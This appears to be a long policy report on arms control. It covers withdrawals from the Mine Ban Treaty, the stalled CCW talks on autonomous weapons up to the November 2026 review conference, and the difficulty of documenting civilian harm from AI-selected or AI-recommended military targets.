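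The countries' own armed forces had questioned the need to leave the treaty or the value of antipersonnel mines. In January 2024 Latvia's military recommended staying in the treaty. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines were a minor part of any barrier and worked poorly against mechanised infantry, and that an army would need many people to watch minefields around the clock in peacetime. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need for us to withdraw". The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability.

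Those assessments are not conclusive. Merilo spoke only of the present, and Finland completed a new review in March 2025 that it has not published. Ministers may also want mines to reassure voters or deter Russia, which a military planner might not consider reasons to buy them. Still, the usefulness of mines can hardly have changed much in the three months between Merilo's statement and the joint announcement. The governments' view of the danger and their willingness to take political risks seem more likely to have changed.

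Public support for the treaty was a poor predictor of whether a government would stay in it. All five governments had regularly attended treaty meetings, voted for the UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines. In October 2024 Finland joined other Nordic countries in reaffirming the treaty and urging all remaining countries to join. Less than six months later, Finland's prime minister announced the plan to leave.

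Other members imposed few consequences on governments that left the treaty. At least 22 members expressed concern, as did the African group of states, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General. The campaign delivered a petition with more than 80,000 signatures, and 101 Nobel laureates warned of the growing danger to civilians. None of this changed any government's decision, and the campaign itself called the public reaction "relatively muted". Embarrassment had helped bring governments into the treaty in the 1990s, but it had much less effect on those that believed they might be invaded.

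### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war remains bound by the treaty. Instead, it notified the United Nations on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Under the accompanying bill, the suspension would last until the war ended.

Ukraine relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against Ukraine. According to the bill, Ukraine had accepted the mine ban because of that promise, and the Russian invasion had removed the basis for its consent.

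The campaign's lawyers replied that the Mine Ban Treaty applies "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. On their reading, the treaty was written for war, however serious the war and whoever started it. This is the strongest argument against Ukraine, because a change that a treaty plainly provides for can hardly release a member from it. They also claimed that the Vienna Convention rules out the change-of-circumstances argument during armed conflict. This claim goes too far, because the article they cite provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves the point open.

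The other members sided with the lawyers. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, they affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine to engage with them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. They could do little more, because the treaty has no court or penalties and few governments wanted to punish a country under invasion. Ukraine is still formally bound by the treaty, but its army uses the banned mines.

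### Was it the speed or the war?

Critics warned in 1997 that a treaty written quickly by willing governments would leave out the states that mattered most. The withdrawals seem to prove them right, though states might also have left a more slowly negotiated treaty once Russia invaded a neighbour. Evidence that fits only one of these explanations would help decide between them.

The war in Ukraine explains the timing of withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty better than the treaty's fast negotiation or Russia's absence does. Both had been true from the start, yet no member left between 1999 and 2024. The withdrawals began three years after Russia's full-scale invasion, and every departing state borders Russia, Belarus or both. Rushed talks are also unlikely to explain Finland's departure, because Finland joined only in 2012 and so had about fifteen years to study the text.

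Norway also borders Russia, but it has stayed in the treaty and publicly regretted the withdrawals. A threatening neighbour evidently isn't enough by itself to make a government leave. Norway hosted the Oslo talks on mines and later led those on cluster munitions, so it had a greater stake in both bans, and such early involvement may make a member more likely to stay. Its border with Russia is also short and remote, which may matter just as much.

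Slower and more inclusive agreements have not done noticeably better. Russia belongs to Amended Protocol II, the CCW's consensus agreement on mines, but has contaminated vast areas of Ukraine with antipersonnel mines. Russia and the United States were both parties to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which Russia left in 2023. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers also includes major powers, but it is a poor comparison because armies gave up so little under it.

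These cases suggest that including the major powers would not have protected the mine ban from a war between Russia and its neighbour. Russia's absence may still have done harm. If it had joined and destroyed its mines in the 2000s, it would have had fewer to lay in 2022, and its neighbours would have had a weaker reason to rearm. But no one has shown that longer talks could have achieved this. Russia opposed any clear ban in 1997, and the Conference on Disarmament never began negotiating one. Waiting would probably have prevented most of the stockpile destruction without bringing Russia in.

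Speed may have had more effect on the treaty's exit rules. A member at peace can leave on six months' notice, but a member at war cannot leave until the fighting ends. This protects civilians during war, as the treaty was meant to, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a good reason to leave while it still can. Finland left while acknowledging that it faced no immediate threat, and Ukraine, which had stayed in, found that it could not lawfully leave. A longer notice period would have made early exits harder. A right to suspend the ban under attack might have kept the five states in, but it would have allowed mines in the wars where armies are most likely to lay them.

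## Why have the talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty, and would another forum help?

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the CCW, the convention that supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans gave up on. In November 2026 its 128 parties agreed to spend two more years drafting a text, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

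The CCW has produced no treaty because it decides by consensus, and the United States and Russia, which oppose binding rules, can each block them. The consensus rule does not explain why the many governments that want a treaty have stayed in the CCW. They could probably get one by 2028 in another forum. That treaty would do less than the mine ban did, because it would not include leading developers of these weapons and because nobody can count or destroy autonomy as they can a stockpile of mines.

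### From the first warnings to a draft text

The campaign now known as Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. That summer Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, raised autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council. A year later the CCW held the first of three informal meetings on them. Rosert and Sauer report that nearly all governments credit campaigners with getting the subject onto the UN's agenda.

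Moving from the agenda to negotiations has taken much longer. In 2016 the CCW's parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, and they have revised its mandate several times since.

| Decision | Task given to the expert group |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Discuss the issue and report |
| 2019 | Consider "aspects of the normative and operational framework" |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
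| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | Elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, legal form undecided |

Each task came a little closer to a treaty, but none of them was to negotiate one.

The consensus rule also reduced the group's working time, as Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda, ostensibly because sanctions kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The group lost two of its five days to this dispute and spent the other three in informal sessions. In July Russia and India tried to stop NGOs from commenting on the draft report. In 2025 the annual meeting of the CCW's parties skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks.

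Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025, after a vote in its First Committee, which handles disarmament. The vote counts below draw on United Nations records for 2023, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the General Assembly's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The full Assembly's totals for 2023 and 2024 come from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

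| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 for |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |

These majorities overstate the support for a treaty, because none of the resolutions opened negotiations. In 2023 the UN General Assembly only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, so the United States could vote for the resolution without accepting any new law. In 2024 the Assembly arranged talks in New York open to all states, and in 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations".

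The expert group finished its elements. By March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that choose their own targets, ThePrint reported. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said it would join the consensus only on a stated understanding about the elements. Shortly afterward, on 4 September, the group adopted its final report by consensus, according to United Nations (2026). The ICRC considered the draft elements a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

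### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the ICRC wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year, and that Guterres and Pope Leo XIV supported that call.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the parties open negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST, a legal news service, describes the 98 more loosely, as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties,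 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons. It also cited a paper it had submitted in 2024, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines. Israel was also reluctant to accept binding rules.

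On 21 November 2026, negotiators announced a compromise. The expert group will elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some governments had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

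The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also welcomed it, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that she acknowledged it could be seen either positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately.

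The compromise did move the talks forward. The parties agreed to draft an instrument, after previously asking only for its elements, and settled on two years instead of the five the United States had proposed. But they must also decide the legal form by consensus, so in 2028 a single government can again insist on a voluntary text. The verb in the mandate probably matters less than campaigners suggest, since the CCW's parties agreed in 2007 to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions and no protocol followed.

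The CCW's wider record is poor. Its parties last agreed new limits on a particular kind of weapon in May 1996, when they amended the rules on mines. They adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but it mostly concerns what to do after the fighting. A claim that the CCW has made no law in 30 years would therefore be true only of limits on particular kinds of weapon.

### How autonomy differs from mines and lasers

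The veto can't be the whole explanation, because the CCW worked by consensus in 1995 too, when it banned blinding lasers. In 2020, Rosert and Sauer compared autonomous weapons with mines and blinding lasers and concluded that campaigners were using a strategy designed for a different kind of weapon.

| | Antipersonnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule has to define | A device | A device built to blind | A function that many devices can have |
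| Typical injury | Lost limbs | Permanent blindness | None |
| Legal principle behind the ban | Distinction | Unnecessary suffering | No clear breach of either |
| Leading governments | Canada | Sweden and France | None by 2020 |

Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any drone, missile or vehicle, and the operator may be able to switch it on for one task and off for the next. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Some existing weapons are autonomous, such as the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and attacks targets it finds by itself. Automatic systems that shoot down incoming missiles have also been in use for decades. A ban on everything that selects and attacks its own targets would therefore cover weapons that hardly anyone objects to.

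Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury, so campaigners lack the kind of evidence that surgeons supplied on mines. A fragment from an autonomous drone makes the same wound as a fragment from a piloted one. Rosert and Sauer also found no pictures of victims or weapons that could represent the whole problem.

The legal argument is also weaker. Campaigners at first argued mainly that machines could not tell civilians from combatants, much as earlier campaigners had argued about mines. But even opponents of autonomous weapons concede that an army could sometimes use them lawfully, for instance far from any civilians, and better software may enable them to make the distinction in other settings. Autonomous weapons do plainly violate the principle of meaningful human control, which would require people to keep real judgement over each use of force, but that principle is not yet binding law.

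The phrase "killer robots" attracted press coverage but made the weapons sound like science fiction, and governments that opposed new rules could call the talks premature. The same objection once held back the laser ban, but it is weaker now that armies are using more autonomy in combat. However, the best time for a preemptive ban, before armies invest heavily, may have passed during the CCW talks.

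Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their comparison can't rank the causes it identifies. Military value probably matters more than the campaign's choice of words. Weapons that need no radio link keep working when the enemy jams radio signals. They also react without waiting for an operator, and one person can run more of them. Blinding lasers offered armies nothing comparable, which made them much easier to give up.

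### Three proposals and what became of them

Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners argue from human dignity, ask for a duty of human control instead of a ban on a class of weapons, and challenge the CCW's consensus rule.

According to the dignity argument, a machine that decides to kill treats its victim as an object, however accurately it aims. Better technology can't overcome that objection, so Rosert and Sauer preferred it to the claim that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate. The ICRC now uses the dignity argument prominently. In August 2026 one of its experts objected that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", as reported in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

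Critics of the dignity argument can object that artillery crews who fire at map coordinates don't judge each victim individually either, and the law of war permits shelling. Defenders can answer that a person still decided to attack that place at that time. An antipersonnel mine is a closer comparison, since nobody makes a decision when it kills. The dignity argument also helps to distinguish weapons that attack people from those that attack missiles or radars, because it applies much less to the latter.

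Governments have largely adopted the second proposal. The UN and the ICRC want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the operator can't predict, and to regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch calls this the two-track approach, and by July 2022 most CCW parties supported some version of it. Thöni described the work for 2027 and 2028 similarly, as working out which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can regulate.

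That approach avoids defining a class of bad weapons, but someone must still decide how much control is enough. An operator with two seconds to approve each target is in control only formally. The phrase "context appropriate" made agreement easier partly because it left that judgement to each army. A demanding standard would have to specify details such as how long the weapon may operate, over what area and against which targets.

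The third proposal has made no progress. The CCW's parties are free to vote, but in 2023 they wrote "by consensus" into the expert group's mandate. A two-thirds majority of the 128 parties is 86. If all 98 states on the campaign's list were CCW parties and voted for negotiations, they would exceed that by 12. The 66 parties that had said in August that they were ready to negotiate would have been 20 short.

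A majority vote would let other states write a CCW protocol over the objections of the United States and Russia, but the protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. The two countries would probably contest the vote's legality and might leave the convention, so governments that value the CCW's other work have reason to avoid that dispute. Supporters of majority voting would thus get much the same treaty as they would from an independent process, but it would carry the UN's name and follow a bitter fight over procedure.

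### The case that autonomy could make attacks more precise

In July 2022 Russia, India and the United States each told the expert group that autonomy in weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that a machine can't panic. Cuba replied that panic might be a good quality in a human being. Panama objected that the meeting was no place to promote weapons.

Frightened and exhausted soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong people, and an autonomous weapon can wait for a clearer view because it has no life to protect. Rosert and Sauer accept that such weapons might one day comply with the law of war at least as well as remotely operated ones. If they did, a total ban could lead to some civilian deaths.

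However, a weapon that hits its target precisely can still hit the wrong person, if its software has selected a farmer carrying a spade. Good results in trials don't guarantee that the software will select correctly in war. The M85 submunition did far worse in Lebanon than on a test range, and people's behaviour in a war zone is harder to reproduce in a trial than soft ground is.

Armies may also attack more often if attacks become cheaper. Suppose piloted drones hit the wrong person in 10 of every 100 attacks and autonomous ones in only 5. If an army no longer needs a pilot for each drone and launches 300 attacks instead of 100, the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 15, even though each attack is half as likely to hit the wrong person. The number could instead fall if autonomous weapons replaced heavier bombing. Laboratory tests can't predict the effect because it depends on how armies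 use the weapons.

The precision argument is therefore a better case for testing requirements and limits on use than for having no new rules. It is strongest for attacks on ships, radars and vehicles in places without civilians, and the two-track approach would allow many of those. It does not answer the objection that killing people by machine violates human dignity. Governments that reject all such killing have to accept that their rule might sometimes prevent the more careful attack.

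### What leaving the CCW would involve

In 2022, Human Rights Watch called for governments to negotiate in another forum. It set out two routes: an independent process like those that produced the mine and cluster munition bans, or talks started by the UN General Assembly, like those that produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. After the November 2026 conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) also urged governments to take the issue to another assembly.

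| | CCW | Independent process | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part fully | All parties | States that endorse the goal | All UN members |
| Decisions | Consensus | Two-thirds if consensus fails | Two-thirds in the nuclear talks |
| Time to a text | End of 2028 at the earliest, perhaps never binding | 11 to 15 months in past cases | About seven months for the nuclear ban |
| Access for NGOs | Some states have contested it | Close to that of governments | Excluded from the final closed meetings |

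The nuclear ban took seven months from the General Assembly's vote to adoption, but that leaves out much earlier work, including three international conferences in 2013 and 2014. The CCW expert group has already done comparable work on autonomous weapons, and an independent conference could start from the group's elements. If a host opened talks in early 2027 and they took as long as the Oslo process on cluster munitions, they would finish in spring 2028. If the General Assembly voted in late 2027 to begin talks and they took seven months, they would finish in mid-2028. The CCW group is due to finish the same year, so leaving it would save only some months. The main advantage of leaving is that the result would be a binding treaty.

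Supporters probably have the votes for a General Assembly process. If all 98 states that have told a campaign they would welcome a treaty voted in favour, the proposal would still have a two-thirds majority with 49 votes against. Only six states voted against the 2025 resolution. Some of the 98 might abstain, though, because opening treaty talks over American objections is a bigger step than telling a campaign they support a treaty.

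The rules on who can take part matter more for the treaty's content. Any government can join General Assembly talks, including those that want a weak text, though the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 talks on banning nuclear weapons. If all 193 UN members took part and voted, 65 could block a provision. The United States and Russia are unlikely to find that many allies against a whole treaty, but they might find enough to support a particular exemption. An independent process can exclude governments that reject the goal, which makes a strict treaty more likely and an American signature even less likely.

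Human Rights Watch reported that some governments privately worried about appearing to act in bad faith if they left the CCW for another forum while its talks continued. It replied that they could take part in both, and noted that in 2019 the CCW's parties had called the convention "an" appropriate framework, not the only one. The Oslo Process ran alongside CCW talks. Still, the new two-year mandate gives cautious governments a defensible reason to wait until 2028.

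Others feared that a treaty made outside the UN would lack authority. Human Rights Watch replied that the mine treaty had 164 members in 2022, compared with 126 for the CCW. This answers the worry fairly well, though withdrawals from the mine treaty since then show that a large membership does not make a treaty secure.

The organisation was less convincing about the major powers. It pointed out that more than half the countries with stocks of cluster munitions and two-thirds of the producers and users had joined the Oslo Process. But these counts don't reflect the countries' size, and the largest military powers stayed out. A count of the countries developing autonomous weapons would have the same problem.

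### A treaty without the five

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel would probably stay out of any strict treaty at first, but their positions differ.

| State | Position so far |
|---|---|
| United States | Led a 2022 proposal for voluntary best practices; voted for the 2023 resolution; proposed five more years of non-binding talks in 2026 |
| Russia | Opposes any new rules; voted against the 2023 resolution |
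| China | Abstained in 2023; has hinted since 2018 at support for a ban on use, though not on development |
| India | Voted against in 2023; has argued that autonomy can reduce civilian casualties |
| Israel | Opposed a binding protocol in 2021; abstained in 2023 |

The United States has hardened its position in related votes. In November 2025, it and Russia opposed two General Assembly resolutions on other military uses of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

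Even without these five, a treaty would bind its members' own armed forces and arms makers. Members could also agree not to export autonomous weapons aimed at people, which would cut off some supplies to armed groups and abusive governments. Investors might avoid companies that make such weapons, as they did when Elbit cancelled its cluster shell. A written standard of human control would give lawyers and military commanders something definite to apply, which present law doesn't provide.

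The mine ban achieved its most lasting result by having members destroy their stocks, which would hardly work for autonomous weapons. A government could remove the software that selects targets and reinstall it in a crisis. Compliance would be hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell from a drone whether a person approved its last attack. Members would need to record who authorised each strike and let others examine those records, which armies guard closely.

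A ban on autonomous weapons would create less stigma than the mine ban did, because violations would be harder to prove. When an army lays mines, investigators can find and photograph them. A government accused of using an autonomous weapon could reply that an operator had approved the target, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it. The mine ban restrained the United States for about two decades, but mostly while the country had little need for mines, and its need for autonomous weapons is likely to grow.

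Governments near Russia might not join either. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which have since left the mine treaty, helped present draft articles on autonomous weapons based on existing humanitarian law. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea among the other sponsors. These governments might accept a treaty that restated their present duties in more detail, but they would find it much harder to accept a ban on using autonomous weapons against an invading army's soldiers.

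The likely treaty would therefore change more in countries still deciding whether to buy these weapons than in those already fighting with them. That is a reason to want it soon, but it also means the treaty may not protect civilians in current wars much.

### Who could lead

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW, mainly because too few governments were ready to follow and none was ready to lead. They counted 30 parties in favour of a ban and thought that a new standard usually needs the support of about a third of all states, roughly 64, before it spreads quickly. The 98 states counted in 2026 are well above that number, even if some are only open to talks. The Ottawa and Oslo Processes each began with about 50 states.

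Leadership is still the weaker point, though the seven governments that proposed negotiations in 2026 have plenty of experience from the core groups of earlier treaties.

| State | Mine ban | Cluster munition ban | Nuclear weapons ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium | Yes | No | No |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | No |
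| Brazil | No | No | Yes |
| Panama | No | No | No |

Austria is the most obvious host. It drafted the mine treaty and introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Brazil stayed out of the Oslo Process, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained in Geneva that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

Belgium, the only NATO member among the seven, was the first country to ban both mines and cluster munitions, and it could reassure other allies that a treaty would leave room for joint operations. Canada and Norway, which led the earlier processes, were also NATO members, but they spent a good deal of money and risked a foreign minister's reputation to meet a deadline. None of the seven appears to have done that yet.

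Canada looks unlikely to repeat its role, given the draft articles it sponsored in 2025. The Netherlands chaired the expert group and Switzerland presided over the conference, so both have reason to defend the compromise they helped arrange. Germany has not joined the seven, although its governing parties have called for a ban in coalition agreements since 2013. Its industry would give a treaty more weight.

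Norway may be the most important of the undecided governments. It has stayed in both earlier treaties despite its border with Russia, and in 2025 it joined Germany, France, Sweden and seven other European states in a paper on the "human element" in autonomous weapons. So far it has worked within the CCW, as it did on cluster munitions until November 2006.

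## Could harm from military AI be counted as mine injuries were?

Doctors supplied much of the case against landmines by describing the wounds and counting the wounded. Harm from military AI is harder to document. Investigators can count the dead and often identify the weapon, but the evidence that software chose the target is usually in the attacking army's files or in a computer that the explosion may have destroyed.

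A worldwide count of people harmed by military AI is therefore unlikely soon. A more realistic goal is to investigate a few attacks thoroughly and require armies to record how they set each weapon before launch. That could be enough to support a treaty, since the landmine ban did not depend on accurate totals either.

### What a wound can show

Buried mines typically take off a foot or leg. Few other weapons do this, so a surgeon could recognise the injury. According to *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, a study of homemade bombs, Red Cross surgeons' description of such injury patterns was an important basis of the campaign to ban mines.

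Surgeons identified mine injuries from the wound, what patients told them, and knowledge of where the mines were. Fragment wounds are especially ambiguous, because a mine and a shell can leave much the same injury. In *Pattern of blast injuries. A systematic review*, Neubert, Gaeth and colleagues (2026) examined 12 studies covering 13,270 people injured by mines and other unexploded munitions. They accepted each study's own label for the explosion and could not rule out that some studies included homemade bombs.

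The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn, quoted in Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, calls landmines simple autonomous weapons. Once investigators knew that a mine had caused an injury, they also knew that no operator had selected the target, because someone had set the mine off by touching or approaching it. But identifying a drone doesn't show whether a pilot or software selected the target, since the wounds are the same either way.

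In *Life after conflict-related amputation trauma*, a clinical study in the Gaza Strip, interviewers asked amputees which weapon had injured them. Residents had lived through enough attacks to tell many weapons apart. But while a patient may know that a drone was responsible, they can't know whether a person or a program picked the target.

### Weapons that select their own targets

Military AI can affect an attack in at least three ways. A weapon may select its own target after launch. A drone may guide itself only in the last stretch of its flight, towards a target an operator has picked. Software may recommend targets, which people then attack with ordinary weapons.

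The best-known claim about a weapon selecting its own targets comes from Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that in a 2020 offensive, government forces "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and convoys using remotely piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

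The Kargu-2 was certainly in Libya, where investigators found remnants of one. Its maker, STM, advertised software that could attack vehicles or people, but nobody has shown publicly that the drone attacked on its own there, or that it killed anyone. The panel's use of the word "or" leaves open which drones carried out the attacks. The panel also mentioned "significant casualties". Some journalists took this to mean soldiers, but in context the phrase seems to refer to air-defence systems. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) noted that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died.

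*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross's legal casebook, reproduces the experts' disagreement over whether the drone attacked autonomously. Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that it did. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the drone could attack autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. Howitzers and rockets were also firing in the same battle.

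A claim from Ukraine is more direct but depends on one man, who works in the industry that sells such drones. In June 2026 the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that Ukrainian forces had sent ten drones to the front near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 to find and attack targets by themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and that the losses were judged to include "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and officially Ukraine has no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

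Official positions are weak evidence too. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that the armed forces were testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

### Drones that guide themselves at the end

Drone self-guidance in the final seconds of an attack is much better established. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that both armies use drones that sometimes do this. An operator picks a target on the screen, and the software follows it even if jamming cuts the link.

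A person chooses the target in these attacks, but the software can still cause a death by losing that target and following someone else. The operator's video would show the chosen target but might not show the impact, because the software is most useful when the video link has failed. No public casualty count seems to separate these attacks from those a pilot steers to the end.

### Software that recommends targets

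When software only recommends a target, investigators can't tell even from the weapon's remains whether AI was involved. The bomb is an ordinary one, and the computer that suggested the target may be in an office far away.

Israel's campaign in Gaza has produced the most detailed allegations. Yuval Abraham's investigation *'Lavender'* (2024), in the Israeli magazine +972, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, who described software that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said an internal check had found it wrong in about a tenth of cases, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though nobody outside the military knows how many of them Israel attacked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described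 the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

*Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a campaigners' guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, states that AI targeting systems have caused civilian casualties in Gaza but does not estimate how many. Any estimate would have to compare what happened with what officers would have done without the software, since they might have picked the same people. The software may also have done harm by producing correct names faster than officers could weigh the risk to the targets' families and neighbours.

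According to Small Wars Journal, armies used AI to help choose targets in the Iran war, and American forces let AI detect, identify or rank targets but leave the final decision to a person. To judge a particular strike, an investigator would need to know how carefully that person had checked the AI's recommendation.

### One attack in detail

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* investigated the attack with the help of Ukrainian officials and drone experts. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news site Meduza, sets out the evidence.

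It is fairly certain that nobody was steering the drone by radio, because the drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas, and none in the group of about six was transmitting. Zakharchenko (2026) had reported three days earlier, in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, that such drones might evade ordinary detectors. However, pilots in this war also steer some drones through fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna and gives off no radio signal, so a full investigation would have to rule that out.

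The evidence that software chose the target comes from inside the drones. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars, with terrain images that could keep a drone on course. The computer was not encrypted, so they could also read code that they said showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. In their reconstruction, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and the software then picked a target there, such as a propane tank.

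The minicomputer alone would prove little, because similar ones have been found in other Russian weapons and a drone can use terrain images just to reach a fixed point. The conclusion therefore depends on the code, and the experts who examined it came from a country at war with Russia. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the *Times* did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

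It is harder still to show that the software's choice caused the deaths. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments. The three civilians may have died because the drone navigated badly, regardless of its target. A person had also decided beforehand to attack a petrol station, where civilians were likely to be. A human pilot might have seen the civilians and turned away, or might have avoided the wall and blown up the propane.

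A careful record would therefore list three civilians killed by a drone that probably chose its own final target. It would mark the effect of autonomy on the number of deaths as unknown.

### What an investigator would need

| Evidence | What it could show | Who usually holds it | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon remains | Whether the weapon could work without an operator | Whoever controls the site | Held by Ukraine |
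| Software and settings | Which targets it could choose, and whether that function was on | The attacking army and the maker; sometimes the wreckage | Partly read by Ukrainian experts |
| Logs and video | What the weapon detected and when it attacked | The attacking army, if they survive | None made public |
| Operator's account | What the operator chose and expected | The attacking army | In Russian hands |
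| Records of similar attacks without AI | Whether AI changed the harm | The armed forces that made them | None made public |

The attacking army holds most of the evidence and has little reason to share it. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia software only because nobody had encrypted it, a mistake Russia can easily correct. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make violations easier to deny.

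The comparison with attacks made without AI is the hardest item to produce. Suppose piloted drones kill civilians in 10 of every 100 attacks and autonomous ones in 5. An investigator would need records of about 435 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. Those records would have to include attacks that harmed nobody, which rarely make the news. Both kinds of drone would also need to have attacked similar targets in similar places.

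### Ways to record the harm

Governments could require their armed forces to keep the missing records. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty already report each year on their stockpiles and clearance. In a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities, governments promised to collect and share data on harm to civilians "where feasible", a condition a reluctant army could use to avoid doing so. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes international standards for testing, evaluation and accountability instead of a total ban, on the grounds that adversaries might ignore a ban.

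The most useful record would be made before launch, because it would survive the explosion and not need a data link. It could list the software version, the permitted targets, the area, the time limit and the name of the officer responsible. For software that recommends targets, the army could record each recommendation and how long someone spent checking it. An army could falsify these records or refuse to show them, so they would help most in countries whose courts or parliaments can demand them.

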